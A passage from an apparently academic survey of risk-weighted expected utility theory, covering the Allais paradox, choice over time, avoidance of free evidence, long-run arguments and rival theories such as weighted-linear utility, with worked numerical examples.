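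The reversal happens because Pettigrew multiplies utilities whose zero is arbitrary. He could avoid it by subtracting instead. The gamble's EU is 4.8 and its REU is 4.14, so he would subtract the difference, 0.66, from each outcome's utility. The utilities become 2.34, 4.34 and 5.34, their expected value is again 4.14, and moving the zero no longer changes their order. So Buchak's objection defeats Pettigrew's method of redescribing outcomes but not redescription in general.

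Buchak's broader complaint applies to both recipes. In REU, utilities, probabilities and the risk function each correspond to something recognizable in a person's choices. A redescribed utility mixes the risk function with the original utility, so calculating it requires knowing both. The 0.66 comes only from Rhoda's risk function. EU can therefore match Rhoda's preferences, but explaining them still requires Buchak's account of her.

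### Choosing over time

Pettigrew and Buchak agree that the Allais preferences are rational. Briggs disagrees, and the problem arises when someone with these preferences learns something before choosing. As in Ahmed's objection, Rhoda prefers A to B but would prefer B if she learned that her ticket was one of the first eleven. With utilities of 0, 1,000 and 2,000 for $0, $1M and $5M, A is worth 1,000 to her either way, while B is worth 990.1 before she learns this and about 1,653 afterwards. She therefore knows in advance that information about her ticket can only move her towards B, which she currently likes less.

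Two decision problems use this switch. Let A+ and B+ be the same gambles with one extra util on every ticket. In one problem, Rhoda can take B+ now or take A. If she takes A and her ticket turns out to be among the first eleven, she may swap A for B. In the other, which Briggs and Buchak argue about most, someone offers her one util to learn whether her ticket is among the first eleven before she chooses. If she accepts, she later chooses between A+ and B+. If she refuses, she chooses between A and B without the information.

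Her outcome depends on how she chooses over time. A naive chooser follows whichever plan looks best at each moment, a sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and works backward from them, and a resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it.

| Chooser | Option to swap | Paid to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | B (dominated by B+) | B+ |
| Sophisticated | B+ | A (dominated by A+) |
| Resolute | A | A+ |

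When swapping is allowed, the naive chooser takes A, intending to keep it, and then swaps if her ticket is among the first eleven. On every other ticket A pays the same as B, so her choices amount to taking B. She could have had B+, which pays more on every ticket. The sophisticated chooser foresees the swap, so she treats taking A now as taking B, which is worth 990.1 to her, and chooses B+, which is worth 991.1.

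When offered a util to learn the information, the naive chooser accepts and plans to take A+, but then chooses B+ instead. She ends up with a gamble she ranked below A, though no strategy beats it on every ticket. The sophisticated chooser foresees that she would end up with B+, worth 991.1, so she refuses the util and takes A, worth 1,000. This is a mistake, because accepting the util and then choosing A+ would have given her 1,001 on every ticket. If no util were offered, she would give up as much as 9.9 utils to avoid the information.

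Eulalie has no such trouble. She values B at 1,090, so she takes B+ in both problems, by any of the three methods.

Buchak agrees that choosing a dominated strategy is irrational if the better one is available, so she gives up naive choice. But she denies that A+ is available to the sophisticated chooser. At the start, Rhoda can't make her later choice, and by the time she can, she prefers B+. Briggs answers that A+ is available in the sense that matters, because Rhoda can take each step that leads to it.

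Buchak thinks this depends on what an agent is. If a person is a series of time-slices, each of which makes its own decisions and can influence later ones only as it might influence other people, then the two Rhodas are like two players in a game. The earlier one expects the later one to take B+, so she does best by refusing the information. Both would prefer that the earlier Rhoda accept and the later one take A+, but most game theorists don't call players irrational for reaching a result that both like less when each did the best she could given what the other would do. If the person is instead a single agent who acts over time, she can choose a whole plan and carry it out, so she should choose resolutely, and she gets A+.

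The drawback is that someone who accepts REU can't combine sophisticated choice with the view that norms of rationality apply to a person's choices over time as a whole. Buchak thinks the two fit badly anyway. This is a fair defence against the charge of inconsistency, but both options have uncomfortable consequences. On the time-slice view, Rhoda predictably turns down something better in every state, and nobody is at fault. On the unified view, she has to take A+ for 1,001 when, by her current preferences, B+ is worth about 1,654. Eulalie can remain neutral about what an agent is, because all three methods give her the same result.

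Briggs also suggests that r might change with the evidence, so that Rhoda would still prefer A after learning about her ticket. Once Rhoda knows that her ticket is among the first eleven, A and D each give her 1,000 for sure, and B and C each give her a 10/11 chance of 2,000. She will still prefer A to B only if r(10/11) is below 1/2, and C to D only if it is above 1/2. To keep both preferences, her new risk function would have to depend on what the other 89 tickets would have paid, even though she knows she doesn't have one of them.

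Economists call a preference consequentialist, in a narrow sense, if it ignores possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. Preferences that depart from EU can't always be both consequentialist in this sense and consistent over time. In Sadowski and Sarver's model (*An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, 2026), evolution favours consistency over time and systematic violations of consequentialism. That makes a changing r less strange psychologically, but what evolution would favour need not be rational.

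### Refusing free information

Rhoda's reluctance to learn about her ticket is not specific to r(p) = p². Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, show that anyone with the Allais preferences who chooses sophisticatedly will avoid free information about the ticket in one of the two Allais choices. If she learns that the ticket is among the first eleven, she faces the same decision in both choices, so she must change her mind in one of them. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an EU maximizer never has a reason to refuse free evidence that she will process correctly.

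In a 2010 paper, Buchak explained the refusal by noting that evidence can mislead someone into giving up a choice that would have turned out better. This happens to Rhoda if she learns that her ticket is among the first eleven, switches to B and turns out to hold ticket 1. For an EU maximizer, the expected benefits of evidence always make up for this danger, but a risk-avoidant person may care more about the danger. Buchak suggested that such a person might have an epistemic duty to look at the evidence even when looking is a bad way to pursue her other goals.

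Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this fallback fails. Suppose Rhoda is 65% confident in a hypothesis, and a free test is equally likely to raise her confidence to 70% or lower it to 60%. If she cares only about the accuracy of this credence, and uses the modified measure that suits her risk function, her risk-weighted score is −0.455 without the test and −0.470 with it. Scores closer to zero are better, so she should avoid the test. It scores worse because it might make her more confident of something false, and she gives that possibility extra weight.

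They leave open whether this counts against risk-avoidance or shows that avoiding evidence can be reasonable. Avoiding evidence is harder to accept here than in the practical case, because Rhoda has no money at stake and wants only to be right. Resolute choice doesn't help much either. It lets Rhoda look at her ticket and stick with A, but here she would have to look at the test result and then ignore it to avoid the danger in the same way.

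### Breaking a decision into parts

Briggs's other objection concerns how people simplify decisions. Nobody can list every way an act might turn out, so people group possibilities together and ask how good the act is in each group. Eulalie can always do this by replacing each part of the act, or sub-act, with its average utility. Rhoda can't always do so, because the value of a sub-act to her may depend on the rest of the gamble.

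Take B+ on the first eleven tickets, where ticket 1 pays 1 util and the other ten pay 2,001. Once Rhoda knows that she has one of these tickets, the sub-act is worth 1 + (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,654 utils. To find its value before she knows, replace it with a sure amount x on those eleven tickets and leave 1,001 on the others. The whole gamble keeps its value of 991.1 if

x + 0.89² × (1,001 − x) = 991.1,

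which makes x about 953. The same sub-act is therefore worth less than A+'s 1,001 before she learns about the ticket and much more afterwards, which is why she switches.

Buchak argues that sub-acts don't need stable values, because the worth of a whole act depends on global properties such as its minimum, and a part's contribution to these depends on the rest of the act. She also shows that Briggs's practical worry is only partly right, since Rhoda can value a group of states separately if it is contiguous, meaning that it includes every state whose outcome ranks strictly between the group's worst and best outcomes.

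In Briggs's example, a frozen yogurt may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Every cursed outcome has a utility between −50 and −30, and every uncursed one between 10 and 30. Rhoda can therefore consider the cursed and uncursed states separately. If she discovers that an uncursed yogurt without a topping is better than she thought, her valuation of the cursed states doesn't change, as long as the probability of the curse stays the same. But she can't split the decision by whether there is a topping, because there are good and bad outcomes both with and without one. Buchak adds that this seems sensible, since a person ought to be thinking about the curse.

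The same test explains the trouble with B+. Its first eleven tickets include both the worst and the best outcomes, and the outcomes of the other 89 fall between them, so Rhoda can't value the eleven on their own. Even when the groups are contiguous, if there are more than two, what one contributes can depend on how likely the others are, although the sure amount that could replace it stays fixed. Rhoda also has to know roughly how the outcomes rank before she can tell which groupings are safe. That is easy with a cursed yogurt, but harder when the possibilities she groups have long and uncertain consequences, as even winning a million dollars does.

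## Since 2017: realistic outcomes, series of choices and rival theories

Winning a million dollars is itself a gamble over how life goes afterwards. The winner may fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit, or buy a house and befriend the neighbours. As Briggs pointed out, an REU maximizer can't always replace such a range of possibilities with a single value. Buchak therefore says REU applies only to outcomes described so fully that nothing left out matters to the person, but the outcomes in her Allais calculation are sums of money.

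### A million dollars as a gamble

Thoma and Weisberg redo the calculation with uncertain lives. They replace each prize with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on Buchak's utility for that prize: 0 for nothing, 1 for $1M and 2 for $5M. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and r(p) = p², the preference between A and B reverses:

| Gamble | REU with money as the final outcome | REU with uncertain lives |
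|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.020 | −0.073 |
| D | 0.012 | −0.079 |

We can see why by imagining a gamble run twice, independently. The chance that both runs reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does, so with r(p) = p² a gamble's REU is the average of the worse run. With A, both runs give a life with $1M, and the worse one averages 0.113 below the centre of the curve. With B, the two runs give different prizes about a fifth of the time. The run with the smaller prize is then almost always the worse one, so luck in the rest of life matters less. Uncertainty about life therefore lowers A's REU by 0.113 but B's by only about 0.09. This difference is larger than A's original lead of 0.0099, so B comes out ahead. With this risk function and these utilities, A stays ahead only if the standard deviation is below about 0.09.

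A more cautious risk function doesn't help. Thoma and Weisberg tried powers of p from 1 to 10 and found that D overtakes C before A overtakes B, so none of them gives the Allais preferences. At a standard deviation of 0.1, powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9 work, but at 0.19 only some powers between 2.5 and 2.6 do. Even 0.2 is very small, since it implies a chance of less than one in three million that life without the money will turn out as well as a typical life with it. Thoma and Weisberg doubt that such a common pattern of choice depends on such a narrow range of attitudes and beliefs.

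Buchak replies that $5M is probably worth less than twice as much as $1M to most people. With logarithmic utility, a standard example of diminishing marginal utility, the ratio is below 2 for anyone who starts with less than about $333,000. She uses a ratio of 1.3 and also makes the curves lopsided, so that life with $1M will probably go very well but has a long tail of worse possibilities, and life without it has a long tail of better ones. With these changes, r(p) = p² again yields the Allais preferences. There is a 0.3% chance that life with $1M falls below 0.5, and the same chance that life without it rises above 0.5.

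This shows that a workable model exists, but it still describes an unusual person. With logarithmic utility, a ratio of 1.3 implies starting wealth of only about $5,000. Buchak gives the curves' variance as 0.17, but in her code this number sets their scale, and their standard deviation is only about 0.11. Her curves are therefore hardly wider than those Thoma and Weisberg found implausible, although their tails overlap more. Buchak calls all these models speculative.

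Buchak's other reply is that people should take the thought experiment at face value. Someone who answers a trolley problem by offering to jump onto the track hasn't accepted the set-up, and neither has someone who worries that a million dollars might ruin her life. People who choose A typically say that it risks nothing. Buchak says that this reasoning is sensible and that REU captures it, even if people misapply it when they ought to be thinking about the rest of their lives. That is enough to defend the Allais preferences between idealized gambles, but it doesn't show that someone who is offered real money and thinks carefully about what it will do for her should prefer A.

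### Loss aversion as another explanation

In a 2017 commentary on Buchak's book, James Joyce explains the preference for A differently. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and what they count as a loss depends on the starting point they have in mind. Someone offered a sure million may think of it as already hers. Getting nothing from B then feels like losing a million, whereas getting nothing from C or D feels only like not winning. If her utilities shift this way, she can make the Allais choices while maximizing EU within each pair. Joyce and Buchak agree that the shift is irrational, because she ends up with the same amount of money whichever starting point she has in mind.

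Buchak accepts that some people choose for this reason, as some of Oliver's subjects seemed to. But she cites a 2007 experiment by Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker that compared the utilities people reported by introspection with utilities inferred from their choices. The two agreed when the inference used a rank-dependent theory, but not when it used EU. This suggests that something like a risk function is at work in many people's choices. Joyce's explanation does weaken the Allais choices as evidence for REU, since the choices alone don't reveal people's reasons. But if a person really does care more about the worse outcomes, she isn't irrational just because others make the same choices due to a shifting starting point.

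### Jacob's two bookies

Joyce also argues that REU maximizers are vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets on which someone is sure to lose money or to miss a sure gain. His example is Jacob, who has linear utility for money and r(p) = p². A ticket pays $1 if an event with a 30% chance occurs. Jacob would pay at most 9 cents for it, since 0.3² is 0.09. He would want at least 51 cents to sell one, because a 30% chance of losing $1 has an REU of −1 + 0.7² = −0.51. One bookie offers to sell him the ticket for 10 cents, and another offers to buy it for 50 cents. If he considers each offer by itself, he refuses both and misses a sure gain of 40 cents. An EU maximizer with linear utility values the ticket at 30 cents whether buying or selling, so she accepts both offers even if she considers each by itself.

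Buchak replies that the value of a bet depends on what Jacob already holds. If he has bought the ticket, selling it removes a risk, so he should accept anything above 9 cents. Joyce objects that, by REU's own standards, giving up a ticket he bought for 9 cents should cost Jacob 42 cents. Buchak answers that taking the opposite bet costs Jacob 42 cents when he has no ticket, but that the two bets cancel out when he has one.

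Joyce also objects that Jacob never gets this far, because he refuses the first offer. But if Jacob knows about both offers, he can compare whole plans. Accepting either offer alone is worth −1 cent, accepting neither is worth 0, and accepting both is worth 40 cents, so he should buy the ticket. He doesn't need resolute choice to follow this plan, because once he has the ticket he will want to sell it. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he may miss the 40 cents, but he never turns down a sure gain that he can foresee. Buchak's reply therefore answers the charge of irrationality, though Jacob needs foresight to get money that an EU maximizer would get without it.

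### A lifetime of gambles

If Jacob should think about the second bookie, perhaps he should also think about every other risk he will face. Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that an REU maximizer who does this will choose almost as EU advises, at least when the stakes are small.

The argument starts with a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson, who refused a coin flip to win $200 or lose $100 but said he would accept a hundred of them. Samuelson proved that an EU maximizer can't have both preferences if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. REU does allow them. Counting in units of $100, with linear utility and r(p) = p²:

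- One bet has an REU of −1 + (1/2)² × 3 = −0.25.
- Two bets together can yield −2, 1 or 4, and their REU is −2 + (3/4)² × 3 + (1/4)² × 3 = −0.125.
- Three bets have an REU of about +0.094.

The colleague should therefore refuse one or two bets but accept three. A hundred bets are worth about 40 each to him, compared with an expected value of 50 each. As the number of bets grows, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, and the REU per bet approaches the expected value.

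People usually face risks one at a time, so Thoma has to assume that the person is resolute, and that a rational choice is one the person would still make after considering everything relevant to it, including later choices. Under REU, even unrelated gambles are relevant to each other. Suppose someone can cycle to work, which always takes the same time, or take a train that may be early or late. If the train has the same utilities as Samuelson's bet, she should cycle when planning two days together but take the train when planning three. Adding a gamble on an unreliable restaurant to the two-day plan also makes the train the better choice. Over a lifetime of such gambles, she should act roughly like an EU maximizer, so the colleague was wrong to refuse the single bet.

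A defender of REU can drop either assumption, for instance by letting people choose how far ahead to plan. Thoma replies that the risk function then no longer describes a steady attitude to risk. A very cautious person who plans for decades might accept a bet that a bolder person, planning for one day, would refuse.

Wilkinson (2022), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves part of Thoma's case but rejects her conclusion that REU offers no real alternative. If the risk function is continuous, REU favours the option with the higher expected value once the choice is repeated often enough or enough other independent risks follow it. But if two options have the same expected value, REU may never rank them equally. For example, a risk-avoidant person prefers 1 util for sure to a coin flip for 0 or 2, however often she faces the choice.

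Even when the theories eventually agree, they may take longer than a lifetime to do so. In Wilkinson's example, a donor chooses between curing one person of blindness for sure and a 1% chance of curing 101 people. Wilkinson says that a donor with r(p) = p² should prefer the gamble if she will make the choice at least 11 times, but this is a miscalculation. Eleven risky donations have only about a 10% chance of curing anyone, so they are worth about 1.1 cures to her, while eleven safe donations cure 11 people. She would have to make the choice roughly 320,000 times before the gamble became better. The corrected figure strengthens Wilkinson's case against the long-run argument.

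High stakes are another exception. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² will later face 10,000 independent coin flips for 0 or 2. A coin flip to win or lose 1 is worth −0.5 on its own, but adding it to those later flips lowers the overall value by only about 0.003. A coin flip to win or lose 1,000 is worth −500 on its own, and adding it still lowers the overall value by about 472. So whether a political leader should start a war can depend on whether REU or EU is correct, even if both theories have the same implications for her everyday choices. Wilkinson argues that such cases matter too much to dismiss as rare exceptions.

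The theories can also agree without resolute choice. If a sophisticated chooser expects to face many risky choices later, those risks affect her current choice in the same way. But fewer of these choices remain towards the end of her life, so she may reasonably become more cautious.

Wilkinson's exceptions show that REU remains a distinct theory, but they don't protect the Allais preferences. The Allais choice is rare and its stakes are very high, yet in Thoma and Weisberg's model modest uncertainty about the rest of the person's life is enough to make B better than A. As in the long-run argument, A's advantage is a small reduction in risk, which matters less when the person already faces other risks.

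### Refusing to toss a coin

People often settle a choice between equally good options by tossing a coin. Doody (2023), in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*, points out that risk-avoidant people may have to refuse. For Rhoda, with linear utility for money and r(p) = p², $25 for sure and a coin flip for $0 or $100 are each worth $25. If she tosses another coin to choose between them, she has a 1/4 chance of nothing, a 1/2 chance of $25 and a 1/4 chance of $100. This is worth

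(3/4)² × 25 + (1/4)² × 75 = $18.75.

She would pay up to $6.25 to avoid the toss, although both of its results lead to something she values at $25.

Doody's own example shows that the coin toss need not increase variance, a common measure of risk. A horse has a 25% chance of winning. One bet pays $4 if it wins and $2 if it loses, while another pays $1 if it wins and $3 if it loses. The bets have the same average payout and the same variance, and Rhoda values each at $2.125. Tossing a coin to choose between them leaves the average and the variance unchanged, but she values the toss at only about $2.03.

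Now suppose Rhoda can open one of two doors. The first has both bets and $2.125 in cash behind it, and she may take any one of the three. The second has $2.0625 behind it. If she expects to pick at random among the three prizes, opening the first door is worth only $2 to her, so she should open the second. Yet she prefers every prize behind the first door to the one behind the second. The order in which she considers the prizes can also decide what she takes. If she first considers whether to take the cash or go on to choose arbitrarily between the bets, she should take the cash. If she first considers one of the bets, she should take that bet.

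Rhoda could avoid the trouble with the doors by planning to take the cash and then doing so. Doody replies that this is resolute choice, which by Thoma's argument would make REU almost the same as EU. But Thoma's argument applies only to someone who sticks to a plan even when she would rather abandon it. Rhoda will be indifferent when she reaches the prizes, so taking the cash never goes against her preferences. She can use a plan to break ties without being resolute in general. However, this doesn't explain why she should pay to avoid a coin toss, and it seems odd that she should have to.

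### Weighting outcomes by their value

Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, treat this oddity as a reason to prefer another theory. They defend an axiom called Betweenness, which requires someone who is indifferent between two options to be indifferent to randomizing between them as well. REU violates it. They propose a new interpretation of weighted-linear utility theory, which gives each outcome a weight w as well as a utility u. The value of a gamble is

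[p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)].

This is an average that gives some outcomes more weight than their probabilities. An outcome's weight depends on the outcome itself, not on its rank in the gamble as in REU. Tossing a coin to choose between two gambles of equal value therefore produces a gamble of the same value.

The theory still allows the Allais preferences. If the utilities stay at 0, 1 and 2, "nothing" has a weight of 11 and the other prizes have a weight of 1, then A is worth 1, B is worth 1.09/1.10 (about 0.991), C is worth 0.02 and D is worth about 0.011. The theory also allows someone to be relaxed about small sums but cautious about millions, because she can give similar weights to all the outcomes of small bets. REU applies the same risk function to small and large bets.

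But the weighted theory gives up the sure-thing principle too, so it leaves some problems about choice over time unsolved. If the person in this example learns that her ticket is among the first eleven, she still prefers A to B, but she switches from C to D. The theory also loses REU's guarantee that a better prize never makes a gamble worse. Suppose "nothing" and $1M each have a weight of 1 but $5M has a weight of only 0.1. Replacing a 1% chance of $1M with a 1% chance of $5M then lowers the gamble's value from 0.01 to about 0.002. A defender has to restrict the weights to rule this out. The theory's account of caution also differs from Buchak's. It gives "nothing" the same weight in every gamble, whereas Buchak's Bob gives extra weight to whichever outcome is worst.

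Buchak cited evidence that rank-dependent weighting describes real choices well. *Prospect theory in betweenness form for binary lotteries* re-examines the main experiment in a seminal paper on prospect theory, a descriptive theory of choice under risk, and challenges part of the wider evidence for such weighting. The reported evidence for probability weighting came only from two-outcome gambles, and a model that satisfies Betweenness fitted the data even better. With only two outcomes, the weighted theory can also give the better outcome less weight than its probability, much as a convex risk function does. Choices between such gambles may therefore not show whether people weight outcomes by rank or by value.

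### Putting the worst outcome first

Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, keeps weighting by rank but lets the weights be infinite. Buchak's theory excludes a person who looks only at the worst outcome. Easwaran instead describes someone who prefers whichever gamble has the better minimum but, if the minimums are equal, compares the rest of the gambles using finite weights. She therefore accepts a free coin flip that could win her $100. One suitable risk function is r(p) = −log(1 − p), which becomes infinite as p reaches 1.

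People who all put the minimum first can still differ in how cautious they are about everything else. An EU maximizer is indifferent between an even chance of 0 or 2 and equal chances of 0, x and 2 when x is 1. With −log(1 − p), the person is indifferent when x is about 0.83, and with tan(πp/2), another of Easwaran's functions, when x is about 0.73. Other versions give infinite weight to the best outcome, to both the best and the worst, or even to the median. When the best and worst both have infinite weight, the theory can't compare a gamble that has the better maximum with one that has the better minimum. Easwaran's rules satisfy all of Buchak's axioms except the two meant to prevent any outcome from having infinite weight.

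The function −log(1 − p) gives the Allais preferences whenever $5M is worth more than about 1.11 times as much as $1M. This ratio has no upper limit, because A has the better minimum however large B's top prize is. For the same reason, someone with this function would still choose A if B's chance of nothing were one in a trillion, which is hard to accept as sensible caution. If every option leaves some chance of the same worst possible life, as Thoma and Weisberg's picture suggests, the minimums are equal, so giving them priority doesn't help to choose between the options.
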